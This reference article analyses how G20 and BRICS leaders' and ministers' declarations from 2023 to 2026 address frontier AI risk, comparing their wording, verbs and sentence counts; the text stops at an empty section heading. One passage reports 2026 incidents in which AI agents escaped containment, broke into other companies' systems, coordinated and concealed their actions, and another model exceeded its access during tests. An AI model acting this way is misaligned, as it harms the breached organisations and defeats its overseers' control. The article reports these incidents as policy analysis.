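# Frontier AI risk in G20 and BRICS statements on artificial intelligence

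## What the G20 and BRICS are, and how to read their statements for frontier AI risk

The G20 and BRICS are informal groups of governments. Each group's presidents and prime ministers meet about once a year, and they normally end the summit by adopting a leaders' declaration by consensus. This is a long text that is politically but not legally binding. Since 2023 the leaders have written about artificial intelligence (AI) nearly every year. They can treat the dangers of the most capable AI systems as a shared concern, or treat AI mainly as a matter of inclusion, development and fair access. The choice matters somewhat because most of the world's large economies belong to at least one of the groups, including the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading systems.

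### Members and overlap

The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its leaders have met at least once a year since the 2008 financial crisis, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* lists the countries as Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 21 members together account for 85 percent of world GDP, 75 percent of international trade and two-thirds of the world's population, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026).

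BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Russia hosted the first summit in 2009, before South Africa joined. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the BRICS Group and Why Is It Expanding?*, the group was founded on the premise that Western powers dominated international institutions, which no longer served developing countries. That complaint is much older than the current interest in AI, and it is useful context for what BRICS leaders write about who should make the rules for AI. The group invited six more countries in 2023. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined, and Argentina declined. Indonesia joined in January 2025.

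The sixth invitation went to Saudi Arabia, whose status is still unclear, so ten is a safer count of BRICS members than eleven. Brazil's 2025 BRICS host website and New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, both list Saudi Arabia among eleven members. But The Indian Express' *Why Saudi Arabia engages with BRICS without formally joining it* (2026) explains that Saudi Arabia has never formally accepted the invitation and that its foreign minister attended the September 2026 New Delhi summit as the representative of an invited country. Press coverage can be inconsistent even within one article, as in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), where the introduction to the summit text refers to an 11-member group but names ten countries.

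Six of those ten (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) are also in the G20. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE are not, though Egypt and Ethiopia are represented indirectly through the African Union. Because of this overlap, the G20 and BRICS should not be read as opposing Western and non-Western blocs. India, Brazil and South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so BRICS members led the drafting of three G20 declarations in a row.

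The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and will host the leaders near Miami on 14–15 December. It did not invite South Africa, which maintains that it is still a full member, so anything the leaders adopt there will be a consensus of the governments present, with one member missing.

### How a declaration comes about

The G20 presidency and the BRICS chair pass to a new country every year, and the host sets the priorities. BRICS has no charter, secretariat or common funds, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and the G20 also depends heavily on its host. According to Mereja's *AU G20 seat*, South Africa chaired about 130 official meetings in 2025, 25 of them for ministers, while the American calendar for 2026 has five ministerial meetings, and Washington replaced most of the South African agenda with deregulation, energy supply and "super intelligence". A theme that one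 host cares about can therefore fade within months because the next host has other plans.

"Sherpas", the leaders' personal representatives, do most of the negotiating. They start from a zero draft, the first full version of the text, and bargain over it for weeks or months. In October 2026, the African Union's sherpa met her American counterpart in Washington to discuss the zero draft for Miami. Finance, digital and foreign ministers also meet during the year, and the leaders' text often uses language from their declarations.

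Any single member can block a BRICS declaration, as The Hitavada reports in *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026), so at the end the host checks that nobody objects. In New Delhi, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the leaders, "If no member has any objection, I propose that we adopt the declaration," according to Business Today's *BRICS flags unilateral tariffs, non tariff measures* (2026). Iran and the UAE had held out until late over the conflict in West Asia, and their foreign ministers had already prevented a joint statement in May.

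When agreement fails, the host can publish a chair's statement in its own name, as the United States did after the G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30–31 October 2026. *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, in The Rio Times, reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said it was "very difficult to agree on a common line" with parties to ongoing wars at the table. A country can also withhold its support from part of a statement and let the rest stand, as China did with four paragraphs at the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. A reader who wants to know what governments have agreed to should check the type of statement before its wording.

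### What the verbs signal

Nearly every sentence in a declaration opens with "we" and a verb, and negotiators can spend a long time choosing the verb. The following ranking of these verbs is based on usage, not an official code. The examples come from the 2026 BRICS declaration and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the statement from an international meeting on AI safety near London.

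"Note" is the weakest verb. The countries at Bletchley "note the potential for unforeseen risks" from AI that can manipulate content, which records the concern but obliges nobody. "Recognise" is slightly stronger because the signatories accept that something is true or valuable. "Welcome" and "commend" express approval of something that has already happened, often the host's own work. For example, the BRICS leaders "welcome the convening of over four hundred meetings" in India. Signatories use "affirm" to state a position and "reaffirm" to restate an old one.

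Governments use "encourage" to ask others to act. In the Bletchley Declaration, they "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities, but a company that ignored this request would not have broken a promise. The signatories make promises about their own conduct only when they use "commit" or "resolve".

Even the strongest verb can promise little if the rest of the sentence is vague. The BRICS leaders "further commit ourselves to strengthening cooperation in the expanded BRICS", but the sentence includes no deadline, no named official and nothing that anyone could later show had not been done. "As appropriate" and "in accordance with national circumstances" weaken a promise in much the same way.

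### What counts as frontier AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering biology questions and operating a computer, unlike one that only ranks search results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" in nearly the same sense. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the UAE. The definitions are therefore not purely Western, although the nominees gave technical feedback and did not speak for their governments.

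Frontier AI risk is the possibility of severe harm from such systems, and it takes two forms. One is large-scale misuse, in which people use AI to attack computer networks or to make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

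The other form is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would have to be capable of undermining human control, for example by deceiving the people who monitor them. They would also have to tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy them with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

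Governments more often write about bias, loss of privacy, disinformation and lost jobs. These harms are real, and for many people more immediate, but they do not depend on the most capable systems. A hiring program that discriminates against women can be old and simple, and a rule that fixes it does nothing about a system that could help design a pathogen. The boundary between the two kinds of risk is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition to concentrate on frontier risks, but they kept manipulation and effects on the labour market, so their scope is wider than the definition here. Disinformation is the closest to the boundary, and it counts as frontier risk only where governments tie it to the most capable systems and to severe harm.

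Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. The BRICS leaders used the term in their 2025 statement on AI without defining it. A government that mentions AGI may be thinking of economic competition, access or danger, so the term alone doesn't show that a statement is about risk.

### Four questions, and the Bletchley Declaration as a test case

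Four questions make it possible to compare texts of very different length and style. They are this reference's own, and neither grouping uses them.

1. Do the members name the most capable systems, as distinct from AI in general?
2. Do they name a severe harm, such as large-scale misuse or loss of control?
3. Do they commit themselves to an action?
4. Do they give the task to a body?

The word "safe" alone does not justify answering yes to any of these questions. Almost everyone favours safe AI, but people mean different things by it. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South (a loose term for developing and emerging countries) AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". That is a legitimate use of the word, but a sentence that uses it this way may have nothing to do with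 cyberattacks or loss of control.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States, China, India and Brazil all supported, is an example of a text that addresses frontier risk directly. The governments single out "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They name both misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as causes.

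The promises are weaker. The governments "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. These commitments concern frontier AI specifically, but they are commitments to study and talk. No government promises to test a model or stop a dangerous one. The governments assign a "particularly strong responsibility" to the companies that build the systems, but set no penalty for neglecting it.

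The Declaration is weakest on the choice of a body. It assigns the work to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including future summits, so no particular body is responsible. For the best-known text on the subject, then, the answer is clearly yes on two of the four questions, weakly yes on a third and close to no on this one. It would be unreasonable to mark down a G20 declaration for failing to set up an inspectorate.

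At Bletchley, the same governments also wrote about fairness, privacy and bias, "bridging the digital divide" and helping developing countries build AI capacity, in separate passages from those on frontier risks. A statement can cover both development and frontier risk, so lack of space is a poor explanation when one covers only development.

### What silence can show

A consensus text records what every member would accept, which may be much less than what most of them believe. If a statement doesn't mention loss of control, readers can't tell from the text whether one government struck out a sentence on it, nobody proposed one, or negotiators traded it away for wording on another issue, such as tariffs.

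At Bletchley, for example, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union met with AI companies on the second day, and the host issued a more specific text on testing models, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China, India and Brazil are not on its list of participants. Anyone who read only the Declaration would underestimate how far some governments were ready to go. But it would be wrong to conclude that the three absent countries opposed testing, because we can't tell from the list whether they refused or never had the chance to agree.

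If a statement omits a point, that still shows that no member wanted it badly enough, or had enough leverage, to get it in. Readers can infer little from one omission, especially in a document like the New Delhi declaration, which has 140 points and nearly failed over the war in Ukraine. They can infer more if the omission recurs under several hosts, above all if the same governments have accepted the missing words elsewhere. In that case, the governments most likely do not regard this forum as the place to deal with the matter, whatever they think of the danger itself.

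The date of a text also matters, because earlier drafters could not have known about the incidents of 2026. In July hundreds of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. They worked together, left notes for one another and tried to hide what they had done, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. In September OpenAI confirmed that autonomous software built on its models had earlier targeted another website. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed in July that its model Claude had breached the systems of three companies during tests, after a configuration error gave it internet access.

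Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was not loss of control in their full sense, which requires that there be no clear way to regain it. But agents that escape containment and hide what they have done show the kind of behaviour the definition describes, and after the breach a drafter could no longer treat the subject as purely hypothetical. The BRICS leaders in Rio de Janeiro (July 2025) and the G20 leaders in Johannesburg (November 2025) wrote before any of this came out. The BRICS leaders in New Delhi adopted their declaration on 12 September 2026, about two months after the breach, and the G20 leaders will meet in Miami about five months after it.

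## G20 leaders' declarations under India, Brazil and South Africa

The G20 leaders reaffirmed the group's 2019 AI principles at all three of their summits from 2023 to 2025. These principles cover safety in more detail than any of the three declarations.

### The G20 AI Principles of 2019

The principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards. It adopted a Recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019. According to OECD slides, 42 countries signed up: the 36 OECD members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Less than three weeks later, G20 ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and committed to principles drawn from the OECD text. G20 leaders welcomed them at their Osaka summit the same month. The OECD (2020) describes them as non-binding. The G20's version mattered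 because China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were not among the 42 and came to support the principles through the G20.

The text that the G20 (2019) adopted contains five principles, on inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation. Most of the principles are for "AI actors", the people and organisations that build or run AI systems, while the recommendations are for governments. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, so its governments gave weaker backing to the advice meant for them.

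Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", so that they work properly "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse" and do not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". AI actors should keep systems traceable by recording the datasets, processes and decisions behind them, so that someone can later investigate what the systems did. They should also manage risks systematically at every phase of a system's life, including risks to privacy and digital security.

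This wording is broad enough to cover some frontier AI risk. If a company's model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, that is a foreseeable misuse, and the company has arguably fallen short of the principle. But the G20 applied the same sentence to every AI system, including spam filters, and did not define "unreasonable". The text also does not mention loss of control. The closest wording is in principle 1.2, on safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", but those safeguards are meant to protect rights and democratic values. These gaps are unsurprising in a text from 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it is more surprising that the leaders were still reaffirming it in November 2025 with no addition on either point.

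### New Delhi, September 2023

The main AI passage in the New Delhi declaration is paragraph 61, the last in a chapter on technology, after passages on crypto-assets, central bank digital currencies and farming start-ups. The G20 (2023) leaders begin with the economy: "The rapid progress of AI promises prosperity and expansion of the global digital economy." They want to use AI for the public good "while protecting people's rights and safety". They mention risks twice, each time in the same sentence as benefits, and the only specific harm they name is "biases".

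The leaders also promise to work together on international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". They will "endeavour to share information" about how they use AI in the digital economy, and will promote responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's targets for 2030. On regulation, they will pursue a "pro-innovation" approach that makes the most of the benefits and takes the risks into account. They do not assign any of this to a body or mention the UN in the paragraph.

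The leaders do not distinguish the most capable systems from AI in general, and they name no severe harm. Their commitments concern AI as a whole and are mostly about using it. They name no body to handle risks from AI. Two other passages mention AI, but not its dangers. In paragraph 24(i), the leaders say it can speed up progress on the SDGs, and in paragraph 30(iii), they promise to help schools and teachers keep up with it.

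The New Delhi declaration's date partly excuses its limited treatment of frontier AI risk. The leaders met about seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, so their negotiators had no agreed international wording on frontier AI to borrow. The document's form is a weaker excuse, because the same leaders wrote quite differently about crypto-assets, another new technology. In paragraph 58, three paragraphs before the one on AI, they "closely monitor the risks" of crypto-assets. They endorse recommendations on regulation and supervision from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of financial authorities that the G20 set up in 2009. They also ask the FSB to promote consistent implementation so that companies cannot move to the country with the laxest rules, and they tell their finance ministers to discuss a roadmap the following month.

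The passage on crypto-assets includes a risk, a task, a body and a date, so a G20 declaration can contain all four. Finance is the G20's original business, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had already drafted recommendations on crypto-assets for the leaders to endorse. The difference therefore does not show that the leaders thought crypto-assets were more dangerous than AI. No comparable body had drafted recommendations on frontier AI, but the leaders did not ask for any to be drafted.

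The copy of the declaration on the Indian foreign ministry's website has "Zero Draft" printed at the top of its pages. The label seems to be a leftover, since the AI wording matches that in the copy kept by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto.

### Rio de Janeiro, November 2024

The G20 (2024) declaration, issued fourteen months later, gave AI its own heading and three paragraphs (77 to 79) in the part on reforming global institutions, after passages on the UN, development banks and trade. The leaders kept the opening sentence from New Delhi about prosperity and the digital economy, and said more about who should benefit and who should have a say. They mention "growing digital divides within and between countries", ask for capacity building in developing countries, and want both developed and developing countries to have a voice in governance discussions.

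They also say more about harm than they had in New Delhi. In paragraph 78, on work, they acknowledge that AI and other new technologies bring opportunities for workers but also "ethical concerns and risks for their rights and well-being". Paragraph 28, on culture, calls for more discussion of how AI affects copyright holders. The strongest wording is in paragraph 29, where the leaders write that new technologies such as AI have "dramatically impacted the speed, scale and reach" of disinformation, hate speech and other online harms. They want digital platforms to be more transparent and responsible, and promise to work with them on this.

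Disinformation is the harm closest to frontier risk, but paragraph 29 does not treat it as a frontier risk. The G20 leaders link disinformation to digital platforms and cite AI as one example of a technology that makes it worse. They do not single out the most capable systems or describe an outcome on the scale of an attack on infrastructure. A government could do everything in the paragraph by regulating social media companies, without examining an advanced AI model.

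The Rio declaration mentions several bodies for the first time. The leaders "recognize the role of the United Nations, alongside other existing fora", in promoting cooperation on AI. They reaffirm a recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. They also welcome their labour ministers' decision to write guidelines on AI at work, and look forward to discussions the following year in a "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force" on AI and innovation. This is progress since New Delhi towards establishing a body, but the task force's purpose is "to support these efforts", meaning everything in the preceding paragraphs, from women's empowerment to intellectual property.

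The Rio declaration also comes closest of the three to naming a particular kind of system. The leaders write of the opportunities of "Generative AI", which produces text, images, software and other content, "while remaining mindful of its challenges". The term covers the most capable models of 2024, but also small, harmless image generators, and the leaders do not say what the challenges are. The answers to two of the four questions are therefore no, because the leaders neither single out the most capable systems nor name a severe harm. They do promise actions and name bodies, but only for AI in general.

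The omission of catastrophic harm from the Rio declaration is harder to excuse than its omission from New Delhi's, because the United States, China, India and Brazil had all accepted the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at Bletchley a year before Rio. Their negotiators could have reused a sentence from the Bletchley declaration, but either nobody proposed it or somebody refused. Even a sympathetic article on Brazil's G20 website does not describe the Rio text as going further. *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchet, 2024) presents AI in the declaration as a central issue for sustainable development and human rights, and points to principles such as transparency, non-discrimination and privacy.

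### Johannesburg, November 2025

Paragraphs 44 to 47 of the Johannesburg declaration (G20, 2025) cover AI, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development". The leaders dropped the sentence about the rapid progress of AI and now begin with the potential of digital technologies, including AI, "for good and for all; to reduce inequalities". They then welcome the work of the task force that South Africa set up, but do not ask it to continue.

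Most of what the leaders say about risk is in paragraph 45. They say they will promote cooperation and "further discussions" to realise AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and "mitigate risks". They add that matters including safety, human oversight, privacy and bias "must be addressed" to ensure "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

In the South Africa declaration, the leaders list matters that must be addressed to ensure safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but they don't specify who must address them. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025) describes the list as "requirements" for safe AI, but a requirement has to apply to someone, and here a company, a regulator or a university could do the work. "Address" is also vague, since a government can address human oversight by holding a seminar on it. The list is partly circular because it includes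 safety as a condition for safe AI, and the leaders don't define "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy".

The G20 leaders repeat Rio's recognition of the UN's role, changing only "other existing fora" to "other relevant existing fora". That recognition supports the idea that AI rules should involve every country, not just a small club, but it does not assign the UN a task. The only purpose the leaders mention is "to empower sustainable development". They only "note" that UNESCO has set up a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help countries shape their AI policies.

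In paragraph 47, the last of the four, the G20 leaders welcome an AI for Africa Initiative, through which G20 members and the African Union can choose to work together. They encourage access in Africa to computing power, AI talent and training, good and representative datasets, and infrastructure. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train a modern AI model and many more to run it for the public, and they need engineers who know how to do both. A model trained on little text in Hausa or Amharic will tend to work badly for people who speak those languages.

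The leaders also encourage "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". They don't define the phrase, but "sovereign AI" generally means a country's ability to build or run AI with its own infrastructure, data and people, so that it depends less on foreign companies. In the same sentence they refer to long-term partnerships and to investment models that produce lasting value on the continent. The idea is that African countries should be more than customers of American and Chinese AI companies.

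This paragraph is also relevant to risk, because a government with its own computing power and specialists is better able to test the systems that its hospitals and banks are buying, and has more influence in any negotiation about them. The G20 leaders didn't make this connection.

Although the declaration presents AI mainly as a matter of development and access, its AI commitments to Africa are also weak. The leaders "encourage" access and "voluntary contributions" of money and expertise, but pledge no amount and set no deadline. They are much more specific elsewhere in the declaration, where they repeat a promise to halve the gender digital divide by 2030 and welcome a World Bank and African Development Bank plan to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by the same year.

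The leaders' declaration under South Africa's presidency treats frontier AI risk much as the Rio declaration did. It does not name the most capable systems or any severe harm, and it drops Rio's mention of "Generative AI" and its passage on disinformation. The leaders promise only to keep cooperating and talking, and they give no body a task on frontier risk. Outside the AI paragraphs, the declaration mentions AI risk only in paragraph 68, on finance, where the leaders support using the opportunities of AI and crypto-assets and "mitigating their accompanying risks".

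### From New Delhi to Johannesburg: the list and the "pro-innovation" wording

All three declarations contain a sentence listing matters that "must be addressed", which makes it the easiest sentence to compare. The New Delhi version lists eleven, counting transparency and explainability as one. Five concern rights and fair treatment: human rights, fairness, biases, privacy and data protection. Four concern how people build and run the systems: transparency and explainability, accountability, safety, and appropriate human oversight. The other two, regulation and ethics, are broader.

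The Johannesburg declaration lists all eleven issues in the same order and adds data governance, meaning rules on who may collect, hold and share data. It also describes the aim as "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI instead of "responsible" AI. Both changes first appeared in the Rio declaration, under Brazil's presidency.

| Wording in the AI paragraphs | New Delhi (2023) | Rio de Janeiro (2024) | Johannesburg (2025) |
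|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI that the list should ensure | "responsible" | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| The eleven original matters | All | All | All |
| Data governance on the list | No | Yes | Yes |
| "While protecting people's rights and safety" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A "pro-innovation" approach | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discussions on "international governance for AI" | Yes | Yes | No |
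| Generative AI | No | Yes | No |
| The role of the United Nations | No | Yes | Yes |

The important items for frontier risk are safety and human oversight. Both were in the 2023 declaration, and the leaders did not expand on either in the next two years, although AI systems became much more capable. Human oversight is the closest any of the declarations comes to addressing loss of control, but the term is broad enough to include an official reviewing a computer's decision on a welfare claim. The item the leaders added is about data. It matters a great deal for privacy and for countries that want more control over information about their citizens, but much less for the dangers of the most capable systems.

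The G20 leaders kept the "pro-innovation" wording from New Delhi in their Rio declaration, then dropped it. In New Delhi, they said they "will pursue" an approach to regulation that "takes into account the risks". In Rio, they said they "will seek to promote" one that will "limit risks while enabling us to benefit". "Seek to promote" is less definite than "pursue", but the Rio wording on risk is firmer, because a regulator can take a risk into account without doing anything to limit it.

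The Johannesburg declaration contains no sentence on the approach to regulation. The leaders recall the earlier declarations, but only for their commitment to "harness the potential" of digital technologies, not for the passage on regulation. The omission does not indicate a move towards stricter rules, because the leaders dropped the promise to limit risks along with the promise to favour innovation. The discussions they want to continue are also no longer about "international governance for AI".

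### Who was missing, and what it does to the claim of consensus

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit. President Donald Trump justified the boycott by claiming that South Africa persecutes its white Afrikaner minority, which the South African government denies. His administration also objected in advance to any declaration that claimed a G20 consensus without American agreement. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also stayed away, and his foreign minister told the meeting that Argentina could not endorse the declaration because of how it addressed the Middle East conflict. The presidents of China and Russia were absent, but this matters less because both countries sent delegations that accepted the declaration.

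The Johannesburg declaration had the support of at most 19 of the G20's 21 members, but it still begins "We, Leaders of the G20". In paragraph 121, the leaders commit themselves to the group's continued operation "on the basis of consensus, with all members participating on an equal footing", a standard formula that they had used in nearly the same words in New Delhi. The formula describes how the group should work, though most readers would take it to mean that every member had approved the declaration.

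Disagreement was milder in Rio. Sousa-Silva, writing on the Brazilian presidency's website, reported a consensus among all member countries, and nobody blocked the text. But Argentina's president, Javier Milei, put on record that he did not support several points, including what he considered limits on free speech on social media. The passage on platforms and disinformation is also the one in which the leaders tie AI to a specific public harm. Its fairly modest wording was gone from the declaration a year later, though it is unclear whether Milei's objection was the reason.

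The American absence matters more for AI than for most other subjects, because American companies build many of the most capable systems and the US government has the most power over those companies. But it weakens the AI paragraphs in the Johannesburg declaration less than this suggests, because their list of issues, the UN's role and the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" all come from the Rio declaration, which the United States supported under President Joe Biden. The United States never accepted the new material, which is mainly about Africa. Argentina's complaint was unrelated to AI.

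The G20 leaders also recorded no disagreement over AI in the declaration, though they did so elsewhere in it. In paragraph 68, for example, they write that "most members" recognise the importance of climate-related financial risks, which implies that at least one does not. Paragraphs 44 to 47, on AI, contain no similar qualification, so the members who stayed probably had no open dispute about the AI wording.

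The American boycott of the Johannesburg summit can't explain why the leaders' declaration omitted frontier risk, since the New Delhi and Rio declarations also omitted it, and the United States took part in both summits. In Johannesburg, the remaining members could have added a sentence on loss of control or biological weapons without American approval, but they did not. This makes an American veto a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though the evidence isn't conclusive, because negotiators had worked on the Johannesburg text for months and may have hoped until late that the United States would return.

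### Counting the sentences on access and on risk

A rough count can show how much of each declaration is about access and development and how much is about risk. It covers only the sections with AI in the heading: paragraph 61 in New Delhi, 77 to 79 in Rio and 44 to 47 in Johannesburg. Each full sentence counts once, as does each of the three sub-points in New Delhi. A sentence counts as access and development if it mentions benefits, growth, inclusion, skills or help for developing countries. It counts as risk if it mentions a harm, a challenge or any safeguard, including safety and privacy. Sentences that meet both tests are listed under "both". The word "responsible" alone does not count as a safeguard.

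| Sentences in the AI sections | New Delhi (2023) | Rio de Janeiro (2024) | Johannesburg (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and development only | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Risk only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 16 | 9 |

In every text, sentences on access and development alone outnumber those on risk alone. The more notable change is in the row for both, because the leaders usually mentioned risk and benefit together in New Delhi and Rio. About half of all sentences in those two texts touched on risk (four of seven in New Delhi and eight of 16 in Rio), compared with two of nine in Johannesburg. The Johannesburg share is lower partly because the three sentences in its paragraph on Africa are all about access, and partly because cuts in paragraph 45 removed several sentences that had mentioned both.

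Some of these classifications are debatable. The sentence on the UN counts as development because the G20 leaders mention no other purpose for its work. The one on UNESCO's facility counts as neither, since a country could use the help to write policies on safety or on growth. Leaving out the rest of each declaration also understates how much the Rio declaration addresses harm. If the count includes sentences elsewhere that mention AI by name, risk appears in four of nine in New Delhi, ten of 18 in Rio and three of ten in Johannesburg. Rio then has the highest share, and Johannesburg still has the lowest.

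The rule deliberately defines risk broadly, so even a passing reference to privacy counts. A narrower rule, limited to large-scale misuse or loss of control involving the most capable systems, would give a count of zero for all three declarations.

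## G20 ministers' texts, from digital economy meetings to the Carolina Principles

Much of the wording in a leaders' declaration starts in longer texts that ministers adopt earlier in the year. Since 2023, these texts have sometimes covered AI in more detail than the leaders' declarations, but the detail is about disinformation, skills and public services. They therefore don't support the idea that ministers wrote about frontier risk and the leaders' negotiators cut it.

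### Bengaluru, August 2023

The digital economy ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023, three weeks before the New Delhi summit. India had chosen three subjects: digital public infrastructure (shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, that governments and companies can build services on), security in the digital economy, and digital skills. The main text of the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) mentions AI once, in a closing paragraph welcoming Brazil's plans to work on it the following year. The answer to all four questions is no.

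The ministers were concerned with ordinary cybersecurity, though frontier AI could cause the same kind of damage. They warned that "breaches or incidents at any layer may disrupt the functioning of the whole ecosystem", and that no organisation may be able to deal with such risks alone. They responded with non-binding principles to help businesses keep running.

Three weeks after the digital ministers agreed their main text in Bengaluru, the G20 leaders wrote a full paragraph on AI, more than the ministers had said about it. Anything missing from the leaders' paragraph had not been in the ministers' main text either.

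### Maceió, September 2024

Brazil made AI one of four subjects for the next digital ministers' meeting, in Maceió on 13 September 2024. The G20 (2024) ministers discuss it under the heading "Artificial intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction". They reaffirm the 2019 AI principles and commit to policies that are "risk-based and human-centric" and friendly to development and innovation. The risk they note "with concern" is that AI could widen digital divides within and between countries. They propose to address this through joint research, voluntary technology transfer and help with data, computing power and open-source software. Their worry is that poor countries will get too little AI, which is close to the opposite of worrying about what the most capable systems might do.

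The ministers are most detailed on disinformation. Their sentence on how new technologies such as AI have changed its "speed, scale, and reach" appears in almost the same words in the Rio leaders' declaration two months later. They say AI systems that personalise, moderate or generate content should be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable", with human oversight. "Auditable" implies that someone can check how a system works, which is the closest the ministers come to mentioning testing. They also see a use for technical ways to mark AI-generated content, so that people can recognise manipulation.

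Little of this technical detail reached the Rio declaration. So negotiators do shorten ministers' wording before it goes to the leaders, but the passage they shortened here was about online content.

The answers to the four questions are much the same for Maceió as for Rio. The ministers do not single out the most capable systems or describe large-scale misuse or loss of control. Their commitments concern AI in general. They credit UNESCO with work on a toolkit for assessing a country's readiness for AI, but do not ask any body to handle severe risks. The negative answers are slightly provisional because the UK government's copy of the declaration skips from paragraph 19 to 21, in the middle of the AI section.

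### South Africa's task force, 2025

South Africa's task force covered AI, data governance and innovation. Its contribution is hard to separate from the Johannesburg leaders' declaration, where the heading of the AI section is close to the task force's name. If the declaration's AI paragraphs fairly reflect the task force's work, the answers to the four questions are the same for the task force as for the leaders.

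The G20 research ministers also met that year and committed themselves to the responsible and ethical use of science, repeating a point from their 2024 declaration in Manaus, Brazil. The commitment is broad and would cover both refusing to help someone build a biological weapon and avoiding plagiarism.

### Three texts from Chapel Hill

The United States replaced this development agenda with one about growth. On 1–2 September 2026, the US Commerce Department and the White House science and technology office hosted an innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers agreed on three texts, which press reports tend to treat as one: a general statement, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, and the AI Prosperity Objectives.

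The "six pillars" that often appear in descriptions of the Carolina Principles actually belong to the general statement by the G20 (2026) ministers:

1. Pro-innovation policy frameworks. Governments should design rules that "intentionally promote innovation", and the Carolina Principles explain how.
2. Technology for opportunity and prosperity. Ministers want to try out AI in public services such as health and education, measure the results and expand what works.
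3. Skilled technical workforce development, which covers apprenticeships, retraining and AI education in schools.
4. Intellectual property policies for AI. Ministers support copyright and trade secrets, but leave the disputed question of how copyright applies to AI to each country's legal process.
5. AI for standards and standards for AI. Ministers hope that AI can compare technical standards between trading partners and reduce duplicate testing.
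6. Industrial innovation and investment in supply chains, including fewer "overly burdensome" permits.

The fifth pillar contains the ministers' only explanation of how AI models become trustworthy. They write that market competition "alongside standards" can help, and that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs". This approach is reasonable for qualities customers can judge, such as accuracy or price, but it works less well for frontier risk. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, such as a hospital, is usually not the customer who chose the model, and can't protect itself by buying a different one.

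The AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026) list nine aims for jobs and training, including AI skills credentials, on-the-job training, industry-funded PhD programmes and better AI literacy for teachers. Companies, universities and research institutions can support the aims through a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact. The ministers accept that AI will have "implications for the workforce", but describe these mainly as demand for new skills. They don't address misuse directly, though they mention teaching about "responsible use".

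### What the Carolina Principles advise

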